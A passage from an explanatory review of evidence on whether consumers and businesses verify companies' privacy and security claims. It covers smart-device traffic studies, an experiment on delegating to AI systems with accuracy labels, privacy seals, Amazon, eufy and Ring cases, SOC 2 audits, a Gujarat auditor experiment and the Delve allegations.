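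The program also let participants mark connections they would like to block in future. People who thought the benefits outweighed the risks were less willing to block anything. Whether the report had confirmed their expectations had no significant effect of its own. The reported coefficient for satisfaction and blocking, −1.26, is too large to be a fully standardised effect, so its direction is more informative than its size. General concern about privacy was high, averaging 5.6 out of 7, and did not predict willingness to block, but the sample was small and the researchers measured concern with a single question.

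The field study cannot show what effect the reports had, because all 35 participants saw one and the researchers asked about satisfaction only afterwards. They also did not record which participant saw which traffic, so they could not compare the answers of someone whose television contacted dozens of advertisers with those of someone whose light bulb contacted only its manufacturer.

### The experiment with simulated reports

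For a second study, Khatun and colleagues recruited 132 American adults online who used a smart speaker, television or camera. Participants named a device and its brand, then saw a progress bar with a message that the program was analysing their network data, followed by a fictitious report. At the end, the researchers told participants that the report was fictitious and offered to withdraw their data, but nobody accepted.

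Every report showed the device sending 842 kilobytes to its manufacturer. One version showed it sending another 90 kilobytes to advertising-related domains, and the other showed 1.2 megabytes, about 13 times as much. In a check with a separate sample, people noticed the difference.

Compared with the light advertising traffic, the heavy traffic did not significantly change participants' concern about data collection, their satisfaction or their intention to keep using the device. The link between people's earlier and later intentions was weaker in the group with heavy traffic, but this was one of a dozen effects the researchers tested and only just reached statistical significance. Heavy traffic strengthened the link between people's earlier and later confidence in using their devices, and the statistical evidence for this was clearer. Khatun and colleagues write that their approach to transparency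 damaged satisfaction, but neither this comparison nor the field study shows that it did.

As in the field study, people who thought the device was worth the risk were more likely to intend to keep it, with a standardised effect of 0.55. Satisfaction no longer predicted willingness to block, but concern about companies collecting personal information did, with an effect of 0.41. The researchers had measured this concern before showing the report.

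| | Field study, 35 people | Experiment, 132 people |
|---|---|---|
| What participants saw | Their own devices' traffic | A fictitious report about their device |
| Predicted intention to keep using the device | Thinking the benefits outweighed the risks | Thinking the benefits outweighed the risks |
| Predicted willingness to block | Thinking the benefits did not outweigh the risks | Concern about data collection |

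The results may differ because blocking real traffic can stop a device working, so participants in the field study had to consider what they would lose. Ticking a box on a one-off online report may have seemed to have no consequences, which left people free to express a general dislike of data collection. But the studies also recruited different people and asked different questions, and Khatun and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

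Participants' written comments help explain why the amount of advertising traffic made so little difference. About 60 per cent of each group said the report matched their expectations. Eleven of the 65 people who saw heavy traffic treated it as normal or unavoidable, as did four of the 65 who saw light traffic. One of them wrote that "all smart devices are using and abusing our data". Sixteen people in the light-traffic group and four in the heavy-traffic group said there was less traffic than they had expected. Twelve people expressed distrust or surprise at the heavy traffic and seven at the light traffic, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

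Resignation predicts that people who already expect the worst have little reason to change their behaviour when evidence confirms it. A publicised failure should therefore set off a burst of checking and distrust only if it surprises people. The eufy disclosure contradicted a specific promise of encryption, whereas a report of advertising traffic contradicts a company's assurances only if the company said there would be no such traffic.

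Participants said that they meant to keep a device or were willing to block a connection, but neither study recorded whether anyone later unplugged a speaker or changed a setting. The surveys of privacy behaviour give good reason to doubt that all of them followed through. In the experiment, participants also received the evidence without having to look for it, so their reactions suggest what might happen if someone else did the checking and showed owners the result.

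### A laboratory market for AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, turned Akerlof's market for lemons into an experiment on choosing AI systems. They recruited 330 people online to make 30 judgements each: ten on whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. In each round participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Participants learned immediately whether each decision was correct and earned a bonus of about ten pence if it was.

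Three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, depending on the group. Participants knew that the share stayed the same throughout, but the researchers did not tell them what it was. The line-up changed after every round, so participants could not find a good system and stick to it.

The groups also received different information. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw each system's accuracy score in tests. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, because the tests did not detect their poor training data. A low score therefore always meant that a system was bad, while a high score only made it more likely to be good. Each of these six groups had 50 people. Another 30 people had full disclosure, meaning they also saw the quality of the training data and could identify a good system with certainty.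 For all 30, nine of the ten systems were bad.

Erlei and colleagues assumed from earlier research that people would get about 55 per cent of the judgements right without help. The table shows this figure alongside the expected accuracy of a system chosen at random and how often participants delegated.

| | 3 bad systems in 10 | 6 bad systems in 10 | 9 bad systems in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy, choosing from all ten | 67.5% | 45% | 22.5% |
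| Expected accuracy, choosing from those with high scores | 81% | 65% | 34% |
| Decisions delegated, no and partial disclosure combined | about 60% | about 48% | about 33% |

When three systems were bad, someone who was right 55 per cent of the time should have delegated every decision, but participants delegated only about 60 per cent. When nine were bad, even someone who used the accuracy scores carefully would have done better deciding alone, but participants still delegated about a third of their decisions.

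It makes sense for people who see only names to delegate sometimes, even in a bad market, because they have to try a few systems to learn how good the systems are. But participants delegated about ten of their 30 decisions, and most should have needed fewer trials than that to become suspicious. Their estimates of the number of bad systems did not improve much either. They guessed too high when there were three bad systems and too low when there were six or nine.

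The accuracy scores did not significantly change how often people delegated. With six bad systems, people should have delegated everything if they could see the scores and nothing if they couldn't, because the scores raised the expected accuracy from 45 to 65 per cent. Participants who could see the scores were much better at avoiding bad systems, though this advantage shrank as bad systems became more common. They got about 1.2 more judgements right in every ten when three systems were bad and 0.8 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

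This partly supports the prediction that a certificate changes the choices of those who understand it. Participants had to complete a tutorial and answer every question about it correctly before taking part, so the experiment provides little evidence about users who do not know what an accuracy score means, and real markets contain many of them. It does show that a simple, imperfect label can help people choose between products, even if it does not help them decide whether to use one.

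### Why full disclosure was not enough

The 30 people with full disclosure could have delegated every decision to a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, but they delegated 57.7 per cent of them. As a result, they averaged about five fewer correct answers out of 30 than if they had always delegated, a loss of nearly a fifth. They still did far better than participants who faced nine bad systems with less information, and got about three more correct answers in every ten than those in that group who saw only names.

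Erlei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people may have been overconfident in their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI even after seeing the evidence. The stakes were also low, with five correct answers worth about 50 pence, and some participants may have found it more interesting to judge the reviews themselves. Everyone with full disclosure saw nine bad systems and one good one, and seeing so many failures may have put them off AI in general. A group with full disclosure and only three bad systems would have helped to test this.

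Across the whole experiment, people who were more familiar with a task, or who liked exploring how technology works, delegated less. How much people thought they knew about AI did not explain how often they delegated.

The result weakens the common assumption that users will rely on a good system once they have proof that it is good. If they don't, a developer that pays for honest evidence may gain fewer customers than it expects, and it has less incentive to provide that evidence. In the model by Zhang, Li and Bao, users who understand a certificate give a reliable system full credit for its reliability. These participants understood the labels, but many of their choices gave the good system much less than full credit.

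Users would find it harder to judge AI systems outside the laboratory. Participants learned slowly even though the systems were experience goods, since they found out after each round whether the decision was correct. Someone who asks a chatbot about a legal problem may not discover for years that the answer was wrong. Erlei and colleagues cite another experiment in which people struggled to judge the quality of an algorithm's predictions both before and after using it, and explanations could make this harder.

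### Accuracy is not safety

An accuracy score measures how often a system gives the right answer, not whether it would help someone build a weapon or whether its developer deletes users' conversations. Erlei and colleagues did not test safety, and warn that people might behave quite differently if the bad systems were unsafe instead of inaccurate. Users might underestimate the risks even with full disclosure, because safety depends on rare situations and is hard to express as a number.

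Participants who chose a bad system also lost their own bonus, whereas weak safeguards against misuse usually harm someone other than the user, so users may pay less attention to a label about safeguards. A good accuracy score might even mislead people about safety, because a model that is more useful for ordinary work may also be more useful to a criminal if its safeguards fail.

This experiment also did not test how buyers decide whose labels to believe. The researchers supplied the labels, and participants knew how often a high score could be wrong. Buyers in a real market have to ask who ran the tests and whether the company chose them. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that displaying hygiene grades led restaurants to improve their practices and drew customers to the better ones. Public report cards for healthcare providers also affected patients' choices, but they encouraged providers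 to select patients who would help them score well. A developer could similarly train a model to do well on the published tests without making it safer in use.

Erlei and colleagues measured reliance on accuracy labels, and Khatun and colleagues measured intentions after people saw reports of data traffic. Neither experiment measured whether people rely on an AI system because its developer says it is safe. Researchers could test this directly by giving everyone the same model and varying only what they read about its safety. One group might read the developer's statement, another an outside auditor's report, a third a vague remark that the company takes safety seriously, and a fourth nothing. The researchers would record how much people used the model, what they told it, which tasks they gave it and whether they opened the evidence behind the claim. If the vague remark increased reliance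 as much as the auditor's report did, developers would have little commercial reason to pay for an audit.

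## Checks of consumer vendors' privacy claims

Nobody knows how often the privacy assurances that device owners leave unchecked are false. Researchers, journalists and regulators have examined some of them and found serious failures, several at well-known companies. With the right software, anyone can see where a device in their home sends data, but what happens to the data afterwards is visible only to the company's staff and to investigators who can demand its records.

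### How an outsider tests a device

To test a home device, researchers place a computer between it and the internet and capture its network traffic. Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, used a router they had built from a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer. Owners can do something similar with IoT Inspector, the program that Khatun and colleagues later used to show people their own devices' traffic. Huang, Apthorpe and colleagues (2019), in *IoT Inspector*, explain that it runs on an ordinary computer on the home network. Every two seconds it sends one message that makes the device treat the computer as the router and another that makes the router treat the computer as the device, so all traffic between the two passes through the computer.

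The researchers then work out where the data goes. A device usually looks up a server's domain name before contacting it, and the captured traffic includes these lookups. Researchers can use them to match each IP address to a domain name, find out which company owns the domain, and check it against lists of known advertisers and trackers. The timing of the traffic can also reveal people's routines, such as when they sleep.

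Iqbal and colleagues adapted a program called PoliCheck to compare the traffic with a privacy policy. They counted a destination as clearly disclosed if the policy named the company that received the data, vaguely disclosed if it mentioned only a category such as "third parties", and omitted if it mentioned neither.

Encryption limits these checks because it hides the contents of the traffic. Researchers can see that a speaker sent something to Amazon, but not what it sent or how Amazon used it. They can still infer some uses from their effects. If two speakers differ only in what people have said to them, and their owners' accounts then receive different advertisements, somebody has probably used the speaker data for advertising.

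### What the traffic revealed

Huang and colleagues analysed 8,131 devices from 53 vendors, using traffic that volunteers collected with IoT Inspector in April and May 2019. Devices from 46 vendors used TLS, the standard method of encrypting internet traffic, but devices from 44 vendors made connections that were probably unencrypted. Seven of the ten vendors with the most devices using TLS had devices that used outdated versions with known weaknesses. Of the 984 smart televisions, 404 contacted advertising or tracking services, and these televisions came from 14 of the 19 television vendors.

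These figures are old, and they describe the homes of people interested enough to install the program. They may also be too low, since half of the contributors captured less than about 35 minutes of traffic. More importantly, contacting an advertiser does not by itself break a promise, so the figure of 14 out of 19 does not measure how often assurances were false.

Iqbal and colleagues studied how Amazon used the data it collected. They set up nine Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account, and assigned each an interest such as fashion, pets or health. On each speaker they installed and used the 50 most-reviewed "skills", or voice apps, for that interest. A tenth speaker, the control, had no skills. They then visited 200 websites while logged in to each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show ads to that account.

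Installing the skills made no visible difference to bids. After the researchers had spoken to the skills, six of the nine accounts attracted significantly higher bids than the control, with median bids three to five times as high. The paper also reports bids up to 30 times higher, but that figure is less informative. It compares the highest bids for the health account with the average bid for the control, and bids for the health account were not significantly higher overall.

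The researchers also found more direct evidence when they asked Amazon for the data it held on each account. Amazon returned inferred interests for three of the nine accounts, and the file for the fashion account listed fashion and beauty among the owner's interests.

It is less clear whether Amazon shared the data. Forty-one other companies matched their cookies (small files that identify a browser) with Amazon's, and these companies bid more than other advertisers for most of the accounts. But they also bid about three times as much as other advertisers, on average, for the control account, which had no skills to reveal its interests, so they may simply have been advertisers that pay more.

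Amazon's policies said that the company collected data when people used Alexa, its voice assistant, but Iqbal and colleagues found nothing in them about using those interactions to target advertisements. Amazon disclosed the practice on its Alexa privacy pages after the researchers released their findings. Until then, it had left the practice out without making a false statement about it. Google similarly failed to tell buyers that its Nest Secure hub contained a microphone, according to Khatun and colleagues. A check that covers only explicit promises will miss omissions like these.

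The skills' own developers disclosed even less. Only 188 of the 450 skills provided a working link to a privacy policy, and 129 of those policies did not mention Amazon or Alexa.

### Privacy seals that attracted the wrong websites

Most people will never capture network traffic, but they can look for a seal from a certifier that claims to have checked. In the 2000s many websites displayed privacy seals, and the best-known certifier was TRUSTe. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with seals deserved more trust than sites without them.

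He measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. Its software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed each site's programs on separate virtual computers and scanned them for spyware. Other tests covered scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites.

Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 13,148 of 528,457 sites without one (2.5 per cent). Sites with the seal still did worse when Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail in more ways and might also be more likely to seek a seal. He reported the same conclusion in a journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (2011).

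A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have one than untrustworthy sites. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Seeing the seal should therefore have made a visitor who knew nothing else about a site slightly more suspicious of it.

Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which an offer mainly attracts people with something to hide because whoever makes it cannot or does not screen them out. Dubious sites have a lot to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive if enough visitors are naive or slow to learn. Otherwise, in theory, visitors should learn to ignore it, and sites should then stop paying for it. The share of untrustworthy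 sites among TRUSTe's members grew from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006, although Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, required a more detailed evaluation, and only three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. If its sites had been like others, about seven would have been, so the difference could be due to chance. When Edelman compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, he estimated that BBBOnLine sites were more likely than others to be untrustworthy, though this result was not statistically significant. The evaluations were also slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

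TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. SiteAdvisor also measured something different from what TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies and did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow them and still send its users an excessive number. Edelman's results therefore show that visitors were wrong if they took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, but not that certified sites broke their privacy policies.

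Stronger evidence against TRUSTe came from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. TRUSTe said on its website that it recertified every seal holder annually. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. In a settlement announced in November 2014, TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 per missed review. Like many auditors, TRUSTe earned its income from the companies it was supposed to check, and a site could pay up to $7,999 a year for the seal.

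### Labels on apps and devices

Apple's App Store displays a privacy label for each app, but the developer supplies the information. *Lalaine* (2022) compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the apps' code and the data they sent, found mismatches and analysed their causes. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) compared labels with privacy policies for about a hundred times as many apps. This is easier to do at scale but provides weaker evidence, because the policy is another assurance from the same developer. A mismatch shows that at least one of the two is wrong, but both can be wrong even when they agree.

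*Honesty is the Best Policy* also cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses that it collects sensitive data. Honest developers therefore lose customers to those who omit this, as in a market for lemons. The paper cites evidence that very few developers created labels voluntarily, the reluctance that Cooper found puzzling.

Official labels for devices deal mainly with security. Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, which began in 2020, has four levels. The lower two rely on the manufacturer's declaration, and the upper two also require laboratory tests. The United States approved a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, in 2024, but UL Solutions, its lead administrator, withdrew in December 2025. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, and its main security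 requirements take effect in December 2027. Makers of most products will be able to assess their own compliance, but the rules are stricter for security cameras and some other devices. These schemes focus on the device, so a buyer can learn little from them about whether a company deletes recordings from its servers.

### Three companies that broke their assurances

eufy promised that its cameras encrypted video and stored it only in the owner's home. In November 2022 the security researcher Paul Moore published evidence that the cameras were uploading thumbnail images and facial recognition data to eufy's cloud servers even with cloud storage switched off. The Mozilla Foundation's *eufy Indoor Cam S350 Privacy Review* adds that the images remained accessible after the footage had been deleted from the app. Journalists at The Verge then found that they could watch the unprotected live streams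 with an ordinary video player. According to MacRumors (2023), Anker gave them unclear and often misleading answers until they threatened to publish a story about its lack of communication. The resulting $450,000 settlement with New York also required the companies that distribute the cameras to protect customers' data better.

Amazon told Alexa users that they could delete their voice recordings at any time. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that until mid-2019 the company deleted the audio but kept written transcripts, which it used to improve its products. When users deleted a recording, both the play button and the text disappeared, so anyone who checked would have concluded that the audio and transcript were gone.

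Roll Call's *Why does Alexa save transcripts of user conversations?* (2019) reported that an investigation by the technology site CNET had uncovered the transcripts, and that Senator Chris Coons wrote to Amazon about them in May 2019. Amazon confirmed in July that it kept some data after users deleted their audio. Children's advocates also tested deletion on a speaker designed for children. In a video described by Courthouse News, a child asked the speaker to remember that she was allergic to walnuts. An adult then tried to delete everything, but the speaker still recalled the allergy.

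Amazon also promised users of the Alexa app that they could delete their location data. According to the complaint, it kept copies in secondary storage on many occasions between January 2018 and early 2022. Amazon discovered the fault in February 2018, wrongly recorded it as corrected that October, and kept finding more errors until early 2022. Users had "no way of determining", according to the complaint, whether Amazon had fully carried out their requests.

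Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over the Alexa allegations, according to the FTC. Its annual revenue was more than $380 billion, according to the complaint, so the penalty equaled about 35 minutes of revenue. The settlement also barred Amazon from creating or improving products with data that users had asked it to delete. In its response, Amazon said it offers parents controls, including the option to delete both recordings and transcripts.

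Ring, a camera company owned by Amazon, made a vaguer assurance, advertising an indoor camera as "Small in size. Big on peace of mind." The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023) argued that reasonable customers would take such claims to include digital security. Yet before September 2017, every Ring employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine could watch any customer's videos. One employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, mostly choosing cameras whose names suggested bedrooms or bathrooms. Ring's systems did not detect him. A colleague reported him, but her supervisor at first told her it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts.

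The complaint also covers attacks on the accounts of more than 55,000 American customers between January 2019 and March 2020. Outside researchers had warned Ring about the weakness through its bug bounty programme, which pays people for reporting security flaws. One reported guessing his own password after 1,000 tries without Ring detecting it. These researchers checked Ring's security, but they reported their findings to the company, so customers did not see the evidence and could not act on it. Journalists drew public attention to a wave of attacks in December 2019. Ring settled for $5.8 million, and the FTC later sent customers 117,044 refunds, averaging about $48.

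The allegations against Amazon and Ring ended in settlements, so neither company had to contest them at a trial.

### What outsiders could have found

| Assurance | Who discovered the failure | Could an outsider have tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| eufy cameras store video only at home | A security researcher | Yes, by examining what the camera uploads |
| Ring cameras are secure against intruders | Outside researchers, among others | Yes, by attacking an account of their own |
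| Alexa users can delete their recordings | Journalists and children's advocates | Partly, by asking the speaker what it remembers |
| Alexa app users can delete their location data | Amazon | No |
| Ring keeps private spaces secure, including from its own staff | An employee | No |

Amazon stopped keeping the transcripts around the time that journalists and a senator drew attention to them. The company took about four years to fix the location fault, which it knew about but the public did not. This fits the prediction that companies break promises more often when outsiders are unlikely to catch them. But the comparison involves only two failures at one company, and the location fault may have been harder to fix.

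Cases like these can't be used to estimate how common false assurances are, because the share of broken promises that becomes public is unknown. Ten public cases could mean 20 in total if half come to light, or 1,000 if one in a hundred does. Companies may not know the number themselves. The FTC said that because Ring did not properly monitor staff access before February 2019, it had no idea how often employees had misused that access.

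Regulators also choose cases for reasons other than how badly a company misled its customers. In August 2026 the distributors Resideo and ADI agreed to pay $400,000 to settle a Nebraska case, according to Vail's *Resideo, ADI Agree to End Nebraska Sales* (2026). The state had accused them of marketing vulnerable cameras as safe. But the Nebraska Attorney General's *Attorney General Hilgers secures commitment from Resideo and ADI* also stressed that the manufacturers, Dahua and Hikvision, had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A company selling equally vulnerable cameras from manufacturers without such ties might have attracted less attention.

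Nobody keeps a list of the assurances that companies honoured, either. To estimate how often companies keep their promises, researchers would need to check a random sample of specific promises, including those about what happens on companies' own servers, which home network tests cannot observe.

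## Organisations that rely on suppliers and auditors

Unlike a household, a bank about to sign a large contract with a supplier can ask to inspect the supplier's servers. Professional buyers also employ security specialists, negotiate terms and can withhold their business until they see evidence, so in theory they should do most of the checking. They do ask for more evidence than consumers do, but they often get a report by an auditor whom the supplier chose and paid, and some buyers don't read it.

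### Trust and monitoring

Management researchers have long disagreed about whether organisations monitor a partner less once they trust it. Some treat trust as a substitute for monitoring, because a firm that expects its partner to be honest can save the expense of watching it. Others think the two reinforce each other. A clear contract limits what each side can lose, which makes trusting safer, and a supplier may show a trusted customer information that it would hide from a suspicious one.

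In *Between Trust and Control* (1998), a theoretical article about alliances between firms, T. K. Das and Bing-Sheng Teng argued that trust and control are separate sources of confidence in a partner, so more of one need not mean less of the other. They thought the effect of control on trust depends on the kind of control. Strict rules and close monitoring can suggest suspicion and damage trust, while shared norms tend to build it.

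Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger (2002) surveyed managers at companies that bought information services from outside suppliers. Managers with more detailed contracts also tended to report closer and more cooperative relationships with their suppliers, and the combination was associated with better performance. This favours the view that trust and control work together, although the survey can't show whether the contracts or the cooperation came first.

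Claus Langfred (2004), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, found a case where trust did reduce monitoring. Among 71 self-managing teams of MBA students, members of high-trust teams monitored one another less. This hurt performance when members also had a lot of individual autonomy, because when people work separately, somebody has to notice if the pieces don't fit together.

Customers see almost none of a supplier's work, and trust did harm in Langfred's teams under the same condition. But teammates usually want the same result, whereas a supplier has its own profits to protect, and customers know this. Unlike student teams, companies also have contracts and staff whose job is to be suspicious. Langfred's study therefore makes it plausible that trusting a supplier can lead customers to check less, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

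### What buyers ask for

Many companies first send a prospective supplier a security questionnaire, in which they may ask whether it encrypts data, who can see customers' files and when it last tested its backups. The answers are assurances, and a contract can make some of them binding by requiring the supplier to report breaches, pay damages or admit the customer's own auditors. These clauses give the supplier more reason to keep its promises, but a right to audit produces no evidence until the customer uses it.

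Suppliers in the United States commonly offer a SOC 2 report to avoid answering every customer separately. For this report, an accountant examines the supplier's controls over security and sometimes over related matters such as privacy. A control is any measure meant to keep data safe, such as removing a former employee's access on the day they leave. SOC (System and Organization Controls) is a family of reports that dates from 2011, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026). The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these reports.

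In a Type I SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's controls are suitably designed at a particular date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often several months. Suppose a company has a written rule that managers must remove leavers' access within a day. A Type I auditor would judge whether the rule is adequate. A Type II auditor would also check when a sample of people who left during the period lost access, which could reveal that managers ignore the rule.

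Even a sound Type II report is limited in scope. A security practitioner quoted in IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes it as a statement that specific controls worked during a limited period, and says it was never meant to guarantee security. The supplier decides which of its systems the report covers. If the report covers January to March, a customer who reads it in November learns nothing directly about the seven months in between.

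Buyers nevertheless rely heavily on these documents. According to KPMG's *Beyond compliance*, some organisations use SOC reports to decide whether to start or continue working with a supplier. KPMG, which sells such reports, adds that financial auditors often use a related report by another auditor, SOC 1, in place of the extensive testing they did when clients ran their own accounting systems.

Smaller organisations often do less. In the British government's Cyber Security Breaches Survey for 2025, which covers many small firms with little to lose, only 14 per cent of businesses said they reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers. Such a review may involve only reading a questionnaire, so the share that tests a supplier's claims must be smaller.

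Checking a supplier's promises can be worthwhile for a company even when it wouldn't be for a consumer. Suppose an independent examination costs $20,000, the chance of a broken promise is 5 per cent, the examination would catch it 80 per cent of the time, and discovering it would save $2 million. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.8 × $2 million = $80,000, so the company should pay for the examination. If discovery would save only $100,000, the expected saving is $4,000 and it should not. A firm with 300 suppliers may be right to examine ten of them closely and accept paperwork from the rest.

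The company and the employee who approves the purchase also have different incentives. If the supplier later leaks customers' data, an employee with a SOC 2 report on file can show that they followed the procedure, whether or not they believed the report. A careful examination might delay a deal that colleagues want and would bring the employee little reward. So a company can demand evidence without anyone on its staff caring much whether the evidence is good.

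### Auditors in Gujarat

A single audit report can serve hundreds of customers at little cost to each, but theory predicts that it is hard to get anyone to fund a shared check. Having the supplier pay solves that problem, but an auditor who depends on the supplier for business has a reason to be lenient. A field experiment on pollution in India shows how much this can matter.

In the state of Gujarat, some industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm. Plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year test of an alternative on 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator.

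About half the plants, chosen at random, continued under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, so a plant could not withhold payment or offer more for a good result.
- They sent a separate team to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
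- In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

The researchers also took measurements at plants in the comparison group to check the old system's reports. Auditors under that system reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the most common air pollutant, when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the reported readings were just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors chose a passing number instead of measuring.

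Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. Some firms audited plants in both groups during the same period, and they reported more truthfully at plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore probably came from the change in incentives rather than from using more skilled or more honest auditors.

The plants then cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with plants under the old system. The fall came mainly from the heaviest polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate figures. The result is still striking because the experiment changed only the quality of the information, not the pollution limits or the penalties.

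The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. Random assignment might achieve little without the repeated measurements, for instance. The new fee was also higher than plants had typically paid, which may have allowed auditors to do more thorough work. A government that copied only one of the changes might not get the same result.

The pollution-audit experiment is relevant to SOC 2 because suppliers also choose and pay their own auditors, but its figures can't be applied directly to SOC 2. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney and get a similar number, whereas two competent accountants may disagree about whether a company responded adequately to an incident. Accountants can also lose their licences. Pollution audits go to a regulator that can close a plant, while a SOC 2 report may be read only by an employee who needs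 it to complete a form. Accurate reports would probably change suppliers' behaviour less if nobody acted on them.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and similar documents. In March 2026 an anonymous former client publicly alleged that Delve had faked much of this work. The allegations, in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), drew on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of clients' draft reports, and on the experience of people at several client companies.

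*SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) gives the most quoted figure, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. DeepDelver's own count covers only one passage, about software that scans devices automatically, which appeared in 493 of the 494 reports. Other passages, including an ungrammatical sentence about security policies, appeared almost as often. This shows that nearly all the reports shared some text. DeepDelver also alleges that the reports differed only in a few details that each client supplied, such as a short company description and a diagram, but the figure of 493 does not measure that.

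Delve replied in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that companies following the same standards will naturally have similar reports, and that auditors provide the templates. That is a reasonable answer to the shared passages, since two companies that both scan their laptops could describe the scans in the same words.

That answer is weaker against what DeepDelver found in the test results. In a SOC 2 report, the company writes the description of its systems, but the tests and conclusions must come from the auditor. All 259 Type II reports in the leak stated that the auditor could not test whether the client deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. They also all stated that there had been no security incidents and no significant changes among key personnel.

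Each of these statements is believable about a single young company. But if each client had a 95 per cent chance of losing no customers during the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 600,000. With a 99 per cent chance for each client, it would still be only about 7 per cent. A template can explain why reports describe a control in the same words, but not why every client would have the same history.

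The main uncertainty is whether auditors replaced the ready-made conclusions in the leaked drafts with conclusions from their own tests. Delve says that it gives customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. The drafts can't rule this out, though Delve's account doesn't make clear why a draft would contain test results before the tests.

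| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's reply | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Delve generated reports from a template | Overlap is normal, and auditors supply the templates | Nearly all the leaked reports shared some passages |
| Drafts held the auditor's conclusions before clients had supplied their details | Auditors test controls after the draft and alone issue final reports | The drafts suggest ready-made conclusions, but do not show what auditors did later |
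| Ready-made board minutes and risk assessments were fake evidence | They were starting points for customers to edit | Both sides agree that Delve supplied such documents, but not on their purpose |
| The auditors rubber-stamped reports | The auditors are independent, and customers may choose their own | No public finding in the sources cited here |

In April Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He offered customers free new audits and said Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, though in March it had described the firms in its network as established and accredited. He also alleged that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences, stolen its data and used it in a smear campaign. Stolen data can still be accurate,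 and Kaushik confirmed that the spreadsheet was Delve's, but he said the posts mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context.

*Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (The Tech, 2026) reports that Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Delve's other founder described this as "parting ways". The removal does not establish that Delve committed fraud, and Chio, who runs a company that sells supplier-risk software, wrote on 21 May 2026 that the allegations remained unproven.

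Even if the allegations against Delve were proved, that would not show that its clients were insecure. Scape, one of those clients, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls existed independently of Delve. That may well be true, but customers who had relied on the audit would again have to take Scape's word for it.

### How the buyers behaved

DeepDelver's account is also a rare description of supplier checks from the supplier's side. Quite a few large customers never looked at the company's report and just ticked a box. Others refused to accept the report on its own and asked for the latest risk assessment or the results of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. The company was poorly prepared and could not answer honestly without endangering the sales, and it lost several deals while it was stuck in these reviews.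 This is one anonymous company's experience, and the account gives no numbers for either group of customers.

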